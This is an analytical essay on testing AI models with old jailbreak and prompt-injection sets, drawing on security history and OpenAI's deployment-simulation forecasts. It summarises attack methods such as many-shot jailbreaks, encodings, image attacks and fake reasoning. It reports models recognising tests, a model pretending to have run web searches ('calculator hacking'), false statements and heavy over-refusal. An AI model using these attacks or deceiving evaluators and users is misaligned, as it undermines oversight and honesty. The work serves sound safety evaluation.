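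In the competition, attacks that beat more robust models generally also beat less robust ones, but other results don't fit this pattern. One of Fang and colleagues' methods succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that resisted most of the other methods better than GPT-5.1 did. Another succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, although the average across all 30 methods was 9%. Franco likewise found that Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, such as those about hacking, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. Attacks that beat the most robust current model are probably the best to save for its successor, but a tester should also keep some that beat only particular models.

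### Five reasons for a falling score

If a set of old attacks succeeds much less often on a new model than on its predecessor, there are at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

The comparison may have been unfair to the old model, because people chose the attacks that had beaten it. Rerunning the attacks on the old model removes the part of this selection effect that is due to chance. A tester can remove the rest by comparing both models on attacks that worked on other models.

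The competition data allow a rough version of this check. The full set of 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, but 344 of them came from earlier successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks must have succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with at most 18% on Gemini 3 Pro. The selection effect therefore explains only part of the improvement.

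The developer may also have trained the new model on the attacks or on similar texts. A tester can detect this by rewriting each attack to use the same technique in new words. If the originals fail and the rewrites succeed, the model has learned to resist the original wording but not the technique. Such training could soon affect replays of the competition set, because Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory all the successful attacks on its own models. They released only 95 attacks to the public, none of which worked on a closed model.

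Old attacks may succeed less often on the new model because it resists attacks in general, which would be a more welcome explanation. In that case, new attacks should also succeed less often, including those that use techniques missing from the old set. The tester should develop the new attacks against each model separately, with the same budget and the same attacking model.

The tester should also include harmless requests written in a similar style, since a model can pass by refusing everything unusual. In Franco's results, Fable 5 answered only 56% of attempts, against 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about equally often on the two models, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, while persuasion succeeded on 0.7% and 3.1%. The refusals do protect against harm, but a developer may later reduce them to make the model more useful, and that protection would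 then disappear. Fable 5.1 answered 76% of attempts, up from 56% for Fable 5.

An attack can also fail because its details don't fit the new model or its setup. It may imitate message markers that the model doesn't use, name a tool that no longer exists, or sit in part of a document that the agent doesn't open. Imitating a model's own reasoning was the most successful strategy in the competition, but it did slightly worse than some others in the replay. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because models expect reasoning in different formats. A tester can check for such problems by putting a harmless instruction in the same place and format and seeing whether the model reads it. If it doesn't, the attack needs updating before its failure can count as evidence that the model resists it.

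Formatting problems can distort scores in the other direction. Liu and colleagues found that some Llama models understood a classification question but did not produce the exact label, which the models had to write in five pieces. The scoring counted these answers as wrong. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 also often ignored the answer template, and its accuracy on one task was only 19% even with unaltered inputs. Running unaltered inputs alongside the attacks reveals such problems.

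Finally, the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in use. Old attack sets are easier to recognise because their texts may have been public for years and their invented companies and email addresses reappear in many tests. To check for this, evaluators can run the same attacks in two settings that differ only in how artificial they look, one with stock test material and one with documents and conversations from real work. A higher success rate in the realistic setting would suggest that recognition had lowered the rate in the artificial one. In the competition, attacks succeeded less often in the coding scenarios, which used real transcripts, than in the tool-use scenarios (2.5% against 4.8%), but this can't show whether recognition had an effect because the tasks and the harmful actions also differed.

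Together, these checks can help estimate how much each cause contributes to a fall in the success rate. Suppose an old set of attacks succeeds 50% of the time when rerun on the old model and 5% on the new one. Updating the attacks' format raises the new model's rate to 8%. Rewording them raises it to 30%, while the old model's rate stays near 50%. Fresh attacks developed with equal budgets succeed 55% of the time on the old model and 40% on the new one. The new model is somewhat more robust, but about half of the 45-point fall came from patches against the old attacks' wording. A tester who ran only the replay would have reported a tenfold drop in the success rate.

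### Repeated tries and close variants

Rewording and repetition can make an easy test difficult again even when nobody is attacking the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test from Google, uses questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one of five models had to get a starting question wrong at least once in four tries for it to be included, so, like an attack set, the test is built from past failures. Each starting question became part of a family of four close variants, and the finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families.

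The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on consistency than on succeeding at least once in four chances.

The same approach suits attack sets, where an attacker needs only one success. If an attack works 3% of the time, a single try will probably fail, and the tester may conclude that the vulnerability has been fixed. With four tries at each of four variants, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%, if the tries are independent. The tester can then report the share of attack families in which at least one try succeeded. The old model must get the same number of tries and variants, or the new one will look worse only because its test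 was harder.

Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest. Their percentages provide little direct evidence about attacks, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception and no one was trying to cause them.

### Attacks that need a more capable target

Variants of old attacks still can't cover attacks that would have been useless against older models. If an attack relies on a skill, the model must first understand the disguised request and then comply with it. Let u be the probability that it understands and c the probability that it complies once it has understood. The success rate is then

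s = u · c.

Suppose an older model decodes a certain cipher 2% of the time and complies with half of the requests it decodes. The attack works 1% of the time, so a collector who tries it once will almost certainly discard it. If a newer model decodes the cipher 95% of the time, the attack works 19% of the time, even though the model complies with only 20% of the requests it decodes. If the older model can never decode the cipher, the attack won't enter a set of successful attacks, however many times the collector tries it on that model.

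Encoded requests roughly followed this pattern. In 2023, GPT-4 answered about a third of the requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read. By 2026, encodings were among the static templates that almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The requests and judges were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but safety training seems to have eventually caught up with models' ability to read encodings.

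Even a complicated attack can work on a weaker model. The method that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B makes the model reconstruct a hidden request in several steps. It also succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo in Fang and colleagues' tests, so someone collecting attacks on that older model could have found it.

Longer input limits made another attack possible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described a jailbreak that fills the input with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. A few examples had little effect, but hundreds often worked. At 100 tokens per example (a token is a word or part of one), 256 examples are more than 25,000 tokens. Early versions of GPT-3.5 could accept only about 4,000, so the full attack would not have fit.

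New kinds of input have the same effect. Attacks with images worked much more often on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on their predecessors, perhaps partly because the newer models interpret images better. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the success rate fell for the other two model families. The competition gives a clearer example. Four of the models in the replay could not process images, so Dziemian and colleagues left out the 230 attacks on agents that operate a computer screen. People who could attack only those four models could not have found any of these 230 attacks, even by rewording the other 2,449.

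## What predicted later breaches in computer security

Replaying old attacks on a new model can't show whether people will use similar attacks next. Computer security has decades of dated records that are relevant to this question. A researcher can pick a past date, look at what testers knew then, and work out how many of the later breaches they could have expected.

### Predicting from a past date

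Researchers call this check a backtest. They pick a date, discard everything that became known after it, make a prediction from what is left, and score it against what happened. They also have to decide in advance what counts as an event and how long to wait for one. For example, someone could take the jailbreaks that were public on 1 January 2025, predict which technique families would work on the models released that year, and then check which ones did.

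Discarding later knowledge is hard because records change. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) follows a software flaw published on 19 December 2025. A week after publication, a forecasting system put the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days at 3.5%. Thirty days after publication, the forecast was 63.8%. In March 2026 the US government added the flaw to its list of flaws known to have been exploited. A researcher who used the later forecast as the first week's would overestimate how well the system had predicted the attacks.

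Many studies of malware detectors ignore dates and split their data at random. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *TESSERACT*. They rebuilt two well-known programs, Drebin and DeepDrebin, that classify Android apps as malicious or harmless based on their code and permissions. Their data were 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. They scored the programs by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

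Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84 when trained on a random nine tenths of the apps and tested on the rest. When Kan and colleagues trained them only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018, the scores were 0.47 and 0.36.

The random split makes the programs look better than they are because malware comes in families. Even in a family of two, if one member is in the test, there is a 90% chance that the other is in the training data. Most test items therefore have relatives in the training data, including some that appeared later than the test item. In real use, the programs also face new families, which have no relatives in the training data.

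Part of the drop has other causes. The programs learned from examples from all five years in the random split but from only one year in the dated test, and nobody retrained them over the next four years, though a security company would have. But a tester who reports only the 0.85 has not measured performance on future malware.

Kan and colleagues give three rules for a fair test. All the training data must be older than all the test data. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. And the test must contain a realistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If a tenth of the apps are malicious, 64% of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.71. If nine tenths are malicious, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct and its F1 rises to 0.89. A jailbreak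 filter will likewise look too good if half the messages in its test are attacks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar intrusions

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Intrusion detectors are programs that watch network traffic or a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. For the first test, which Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, the laboratory simulated an air force base with hundreds of users. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, tuned their detectors on it, and then had to find the attacks in two more weeks of unlabelled traffic.

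*Results of the DARPA 1998 Offline Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Cunningham and colleagues, 1999) reports that the unlabelled weeks contained 80 attacks of types that had appeared in training and 40 of new types. At a setting that allowed ten false alarms a day, the two best detectors in each of four attack categories caught on average between 63% and 93% of the familiar attacks. They caught fewer than 25% of the new attacks in two categories, break-ins by outsiders and attacks that overload or crash a machine, which together contained 26 of the 40 new attacks. They did about as well on new attacks as on familiar ones in the other two categories, scans for weak points and attempts by an ordinary user to gain administrator rights. Some of these groups are tiny, with only three new scans and five familiar break-ins by outsiders.

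The new attacks that the detectors caught had left familiar traces. Those aimed at gaining administrator rights exploited different weaknesses from the old ones, but most still ended with the attacker typing commands as an administrator, which the detectors had learned to recognise. When the traces changed, most detectors missed even crude attacks. Almost every detector missed one that sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within seconds. Most also missed a version of a familiar attack that differed only in the size of the files the attacker downloaded.

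Lincoln Laboratory designed the 1999 test mainly to see whether detectors could catch attacks they had no examples of. Eight groups entered 18 detectors, and the laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) reported in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the best detector in each category caught, on average, 72% of the undisguised old attacks and 19% of the new ones. No detector caught any instance of ten of the 58 types. For another 11 types, the best detector found half the instances or fewer.

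Most of the misses had mundane causes. Some detectors didn't examine the kind of traffic that carried the attack. Others had a rule with a fixed threshold that caught only fast scans, so slow ones escaped. Disguised attacks no longer matched the rules written for the originals. Many detectors also did badly on Windows NT, which the laboratory had just added and the groups had little experience with. A later analysis found that specific rules could have caught all but two of the Windows NT attacks with few false alarms, though people can write such rules only for attacks they already know about.

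Lippmann and colleagues also propose a way to predict misses without any record of which attacks worked before. A detector will miss an attack if the data it reads contain no trace of the attack, or if it doesn't extract the relevant feature from those data. A tester could reason about an AI model in the same way, for instance by checking whether a filter reads images. However, Lippmann and colleagues worked out this method after seeing the results, so the test doesn't show how well it would have predicted misses in advance.

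Critics focused on the simulated traffic. John McHugh objected in 2000 that the laboratory had published little evidence that this traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that matter for false alarms. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that several technical fields in the simulated messages were far more regular than in real ones. A detector of unusual traffic could therefore flag an attack because of an artifact of the simulation. The laboratory itself warned in its report that its low false-alarm rates may not hold elsewhere, since the traffic was light and steady and came from a simple network. These faults would mostly make detectors look too good, so they are a poor explanation for the low scores on new attacks.

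A better objection is that the laboratory's staff chose or wrote the new attacks. The 19% therefore depends on how unusual their choices were, and can't be used to estimate how often real attackers get past a detector with something new. The 1998 results are still useful because they suggest that performance on known attacks carries over to new attacks that leave the same traces, but drops sharply on those that leave different ones.

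### A test set of viruses in circulation

The antivirus industry once relied on a test set of familiar attacks. In 1993, the researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a record of viruses that were infecting real users. A virus got onto the main list when at least two volunteer reporters, most of whom worked for antivirus companies, sent in a sample. Testing with the list was an improvement on testing with large collections of viruses that had never spread. From 1998, the magazine *Virus Bulletin* gave its VB100 award to products that detected everything on the current list without flagging any harmless file.

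By the mid-2000s the list no longer matched what criminals were doing. It covered programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, while attackers had largely moved to Trojans, which don't. It came out monthly, but new malware appeared every day. Antivirus companies could also get the samples beforehand, so a perfect score mostly showed that a company had kept up with the list. Andreas Marx and Frank Dessmann made this case in 2007 in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*

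*Virus Bulletin* kept the award, but in 2009 it added something close to a backtest. It froze each product on a set day, then measured detection separately on malware first seen in the three weeks before that day and in the week after. The old list still supported the regression claim that known holes remain closed. The results for the week after the freeze provided evidence about new malware, but only a week ahead.

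### Old flaws in a new form

Neither the DARPA tests nor the WildList can show how many real attacks are new. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, has counted this for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before users can get a fix. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* reports that six of the 24 detected that year were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 detected by mid-June 2022 were variants of earlier flaws. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 17 variants among the 41 detected in all of 2022. Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

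The share rose from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022, but with numbers this small the rise could be due to chance. Google also suggests that analysts may have become better at recognising variants.

Most variants worked because the developer had blocked one route to the flaw and left others open. In one iPhone case, the fix checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. One group of attackers used the same method to exploit four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer between 2018 and early 2020. Microsoft issued a patch between two of these exploits, but it didn't work at all, and code demonstrating the flaw still ran on the patched version.

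Running the old exploit again would have exposed that faulty patch, and it would also have helped where a fix was later undone. In a separate post, Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Safari's browser engine that was fixed in 2013, reintroduced in 2016 and found being exploited in 2022. But Google's list marks only two of the 17 variants from 2022 as regressions of an earlier fix. For most of the others, the old exploit would have failed, and a tester who ran only that exploit would have passed the software. This is the best evidence from computer security for testing variants of past attacks as well as the attacks themselves.

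The link between some zero-days of 2022 and earlier flaws is weaker evidence about how many attacks a test based on variants of public flaws would prevent. Analysts identified the link after they had the new exploit. Nobody listed likely variants in 2021 and checked the list a year later. A flaw can have many conceivable variants, and attackers need only one. The other 24 zero-days of 2022 had no known precedent, so the test would probably have missed them.

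The counts also include only exploits that somebody detected. Defenders know what to look for after the first attack, so they may well notice variants more often than new flaws. If they were twice as likely to detect a variant, the true share of variants in 2022 would have been about 26% rather than 41%. The share is also uncertain because attackers hold some exploits back, and because exploits that need no click from the victim may leave no visible sign or web link to trace.

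For the same reason, a change in the total is hard to interpret. Detected zero-days fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022. Fewer flaws might have been left to exploit, attackers might have managed with simpler methods, or defenders might have missed more zero-days. Google thinks both improvements and setbacks contributed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports higher totals since then, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, but doesn't separate variants from new flaws in these totals.

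### Severity scores and exploit forecasts

Companies can't fix every published flaw at once, so they need to guess which ones attackers will use. They can use two common scores from FIRST, an international association of security teams. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. An analyst judges, among other things, whether an attacker needs an account on the machine and how much damage the flaw allows. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model trained on records of past exploitation, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

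Unlike CVSS, EPSS was built to predict attacks. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't account for how much harm an attack would do, so a company might reasonably fix a severe flaw before a milder one that is more likely to be attacked. EPSS also uses analysts' CVSS judgements as inputs, along with the vendor, published attack code, online discussion and other data. Comparing the two scores therefore shows what past data add to expert judgement, rather than how well each predicts attacks alone.

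Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) backtested version 3 of EPSS in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, made forecasts on 1 December, and compared these with the exploitation that sensors recorded up to 30 December. They measured coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a company would have fixed by following the score, and efficiency, the share of its fixes that would have gone to flaws attackers exploited.

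The table shows their results, the version 4 results from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the results of Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, which used only new flaws. Empirical Security develops EPSS.

| Test | Score | Flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws, December 2022 | CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| | EPSS v3 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
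| All flaws, at the release of v4 | CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| | EPSS v4 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| New flaws, March to December 2025 | CVSS | 5% | 12.5% | 0.26% |
| | EPSS v4 | 5% | 40.0% | 0.83% |
| New flaws, January to March 2026 | CVSS | 5% | 36.4% | 0.53% |
| | EPSS v4 | 5% | 27.3% | 0.40% |

Across all published flaws, the forecasts learned from past exploitation predicted later exploitation far better than severity scores did. A company that used EPSS v4 could fix about as many exploited flaws as one that fixed every flaw with a severity score of 7 or higher, with roughly an eighth of the work.

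But this test includes flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Sensors record attacks on about 12,000 different flaws each month, and predicting that a widely used attack will continue is fairly easy. For a harder test, Martinuz and Ceravolo froze both scores 30 days after each flaw's publication and removed any flaw already on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. Then they checked which of the remaining flaws joined the list within the next 180 days.

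Of the 38,368 flaws in the 2025 group, 40 were later added to the list. A company that fixed the 5% of flaws with the highest EPSS scores would have covered 16 of those 40, compared with five using CVSS and about two picking at random. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 11 such flaws, and CVSS did slightly better, covering four to EPSS's three. In both periods, more than half of the flaws (21 of 40 and six of 11) were outside the top 5% on both scores.

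The CVSS results depend partly on luck, because CVSS scores have only one decimal place and thousands of flaws can tie. In 2025, 3,743 flaws scored 9.8, but the 5% budget had room for only 1,678 of them, so Martinuz and Ceravolo took the earliest published. With the luckiest choice among the tied flaws, CVSS would have covered nine of the 40, still well short of 16. In early 2026, CVSS could have covered anywhere from one to five depending on the choice, so the results for that quarter don't show which score is better.

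Using both scores didn't help much more than fixing more of the flaws ranked highest by one. In 2025 the two lists together held 3,570 flaws and covered 19 of the 40. A company that fixed the top 10% by EPSS alone, or 3,837 flaws, would have covered 20.

EPSS's coverage was much lower for new flaws than in the developers' tests, but the newness of the flaws wasn't the only difference. In December 2022 the government list contained only 5.9% of the flaws that sensors detected attackers trying to exploit, so some of EPSS's apparent false alarms in 2025 may have been right. The test on new flaws also used a smaller budget and a longer time window. Even so, it seems likely that a good part of EPSS's accuracy comes from flaws with a history.

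Another limitation is that most sensors can recognise only exploits for which someone has written a signature. EPSS is therefore trained and tested on attacks that defenders already know about, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge. An AI developer who trained a forecasting model on the jailbreaks its filter had flagged, and scored it on what the filter flagged next, would have the same problem and might overestimate the model's accuracy.

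These forecasts also need updating. Version 3 slowly lost a little accuracy over its two years of use. Version 5, the current one, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that on data from May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure of how well they rank exploited flaws above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.

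### Planting bugs on purpose

Testers who have too few real failures can make artificial ones. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and the tester checks whether the existing tests detect them. René Just and colleagues compared such changes with 357 real faults in five open-source programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also caught artificial changes that other tests had missed, so the changes were a reasonable substitute for most real faults. In 2018, Mike Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak link between catching artificial changes and catching real faults when they compared test sets of the same size. Larger sets catch more of both, which makes the link look stronger when sets of different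 sizes are compared.

The results for fuzzers, which look for inputs that crash software, are worse. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), by Joshua Bundt and colleagues, tested eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the bugs researchers had planted but none of the 50 known real bugs in the same programs. The planted bugs lay in different places from the real ones, relative to the code that the fuzzers usually reached. A developer who judged a fuzzer by planted bugs alone would have greatly overestimated its ability to find real ones.

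These two cases suggest a way to check whether artificial attacks on AI models are useful, though they don't settle the question. A tester can take failures that attackers found after some date and see whether models that resisted the artificial attacks also avoided those failures.

### Patches and retraining

Some of these lessons apply fairly directly to AI models. A random split of jailbreaks will put closely related ones on both sides, as it does with malware. Attackers also switch targets when one gets harder to attack. Detected zero-days in web browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, which Google attributes partly to better browser defences and partly to attackers choosing other components. A test set of browser attacks would have shown the improvement but not the shift to other components, just as a test set written for chatbots misses attacks that depend on tools.

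The numbers don't carry over to language models, because developers repair software and models differently. The 41% of zero-days that were variants is therefore no guide to the share of future jailbreaks that will be variants. A software flaw usually sits in identifiable lines of code, so an engineer can find the cause, change a few lines, and search for the same mistake elsewhere. The fix leaves most of the program as it was, so a neighbouring flaw tends to survive, and attackers know where to look for it. A language model has no such lines, and developers usually respond to a jailbreak by adding filters or retraining. Retraining can change how the model handles every input. It may block a whole family of techniques, including variants that nobody has thought of, or it may teach the model to refuse only one form of words.

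Fixes also reach users at different speeds. In ordinary software, past exploitation predicts later exploitation well partly because so many machines stay vulnerable. A typical company fixes only about 15% of its open flaws in a month. For one flaw in a graphics chip used in Android phones, the chip's designer released a fix in October 2022, Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, and Android included the fix only in April 2023. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer in a day, after which an attack's past popularity may predict little about its future use. Downloaded models are more like the phones, because nobody can force their owners to update.

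Retraining also gives AI testers a stronger reason than software engineers have to keep exact copies of old attacks. An old software flaw usually returns because someone has undone a particular fix, which is fairly rare, but any round of training could make a model vulnerable to an old attack again, even if no one changed the original fix. GPT-3.5, for instance, became easier to jailbreak after one of its updates. A family of attacks that has failed for three years still belongs in the next test, because the model that resisted it may share little with the one about to be released.

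## What predicted later failures in deployed AI models

AI has few dated records compared with computer security. The most detailed check so far comes from OpenAI, which forecast how often its models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with what happened. In a rare comparison of prompt sources, the study scored forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models fail and forecasts based on a random sample of conversations. Other researchers have tested whether programs trained on known jailbreaks recognise later or unfamiliar ones.

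### Replaying ordinary conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call OpenAI's method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample users' messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
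3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the instructions for the grader, another language model, and count the replies it marks in each category. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The data were about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

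For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. After release, the rates for these categories ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

### Past failures against a random sample

For disallowed content, OpenAI already had the Challenging Prompts set described earlier, built from real prompts that older models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the set was added to supplement an older one that had become too easy, and warns that error rates on it don't represent average traffic. The prompts don't have to be attacks, but like an in-the-wild set, the set records past failures.

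Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories. Over three successive releases, those nine categories give 27 cases in which the rate in real use rose or fell. The table shows how often each method predicted the direction of the change.

| Change in real use | Cases | Random sample correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
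| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The random sample did much better on large changes, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model. On small changes, both methods did about as well as guessing.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt in the set, so it could not forecast those changes. Without that category, the random sample was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. If the three extremism changes are counted as misses, the methods disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, and the random sample was right on all five. If the methods were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence favours random sampling but is far from conclusive, partly because the same categories recur across releases and the changes are therefore not fully independent.

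All eight Challenging Prompts forecasts for GPT-5.1 were for increases, but the actual rate fell in four of the categories. For example, the rate of help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, while the failure rate on the corresponding prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

A new model can do worse than an old one on a test set of difficult prompts and still fail less often in deployment. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 user messages resemble the prompts in the test set. The old model fails on 2% of these and 0.03% of the other 99,800, for a total of about 34 failures. The new model fails on 4% of the difficult messages but only 0.01% of the rest, for a total of about 18. Its failure rate on the test set is twice as high, but users see about half as many failures.

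*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting failure rates by how common each kind of harm is in real use. This helps when a test gives rare and common harms equal weight, but it wouldn't fix the example above, where the problem is the mix of easy and difficult messages within a category.

A benchmark can also miss a change in a model's behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet their benchmark scores were similar.

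Williams and colleagues also tried to turn scores on Challenging Prompts into failure rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models, on a logarithmic scale, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The random sample gave a more accurate forecast than the line in six of nine categories. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The random sample predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so a better conversion might narrow the gap between the two methods.

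The extremism prompts later became informative again, when GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of them after three predecessors had passed them all. Its score on the hate prompts also fell, but OpenAI traced that decline to requests to translate offensive text, and OpenAI's rules allow such translations. A drop in score on a small curated set therefore needs checking by hand before anyone treats it as a forecast.

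### Beating a forecast of no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues publicly recorded their hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast across the 20 categories, along with how they would test it. Simulation scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the hypothesis.

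The previous model's failure rates had a better average score than simulation, but only because of one category, stating facts that the model's own reasoning suggested were untrue. GPT-5.4 did this in 322 of every 100,000 replies. The previous model's rate was 268, and simulation predicted 127. The scoring rule penalises a forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, so errors on common failures tend to affect the score most.

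Simulation did better on the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, beating the no-change forecast in eight. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed.

The second preregistered hypothesis was that simulation would predict failures better than the rates derived from Challenging Prompts. It did, with p = 0.047, but the evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered before GPT-5.4's release gave p = 0.13. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which gave p = 0.006. They then corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were, which changed the p-value to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing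 the outcomes, they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and the search after release found none. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, had introduced a new kind that the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. When they later applied the method to GPT-5.1, the automatic search found calculator hacking in the simulated replies, so the method could have caught the problem before release, even though no list of earlier failures could have included it.

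Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The forecast that assumed no change was 11.0.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because these messages matched real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. Differences between that environment and the real product explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Testers who replay attacks on agents could have the same problem, since a badly imitated tool may distort the result more than an outdated prompt does.

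Simulated tool responses can be hard to tell from real ones. For coding agents, the researchers had another model invent the tools' responses. A judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time when that model could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of real tool responses, and could consult read-only copies of network services. Without that help, the judge made the mistake 11.6% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI used simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol.

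OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Checking forecasts also requires keeping the measurement fixed until the results are in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly check the forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

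### Old conversations, new models

The random samples came from the previous model's conversations, which were at most a few months old. Williams and colleagues also tried much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to let researchers publish the chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

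Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which model would have the lower failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%. Conversations two to three years old are therefore still useful for predicting how often a new model will fail, although they are a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

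*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a larger version of the test with five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use. Old inputs can therefore reveal a failure that no earlier model had, as long as testers also kept inputs that caused no trouble at the time.

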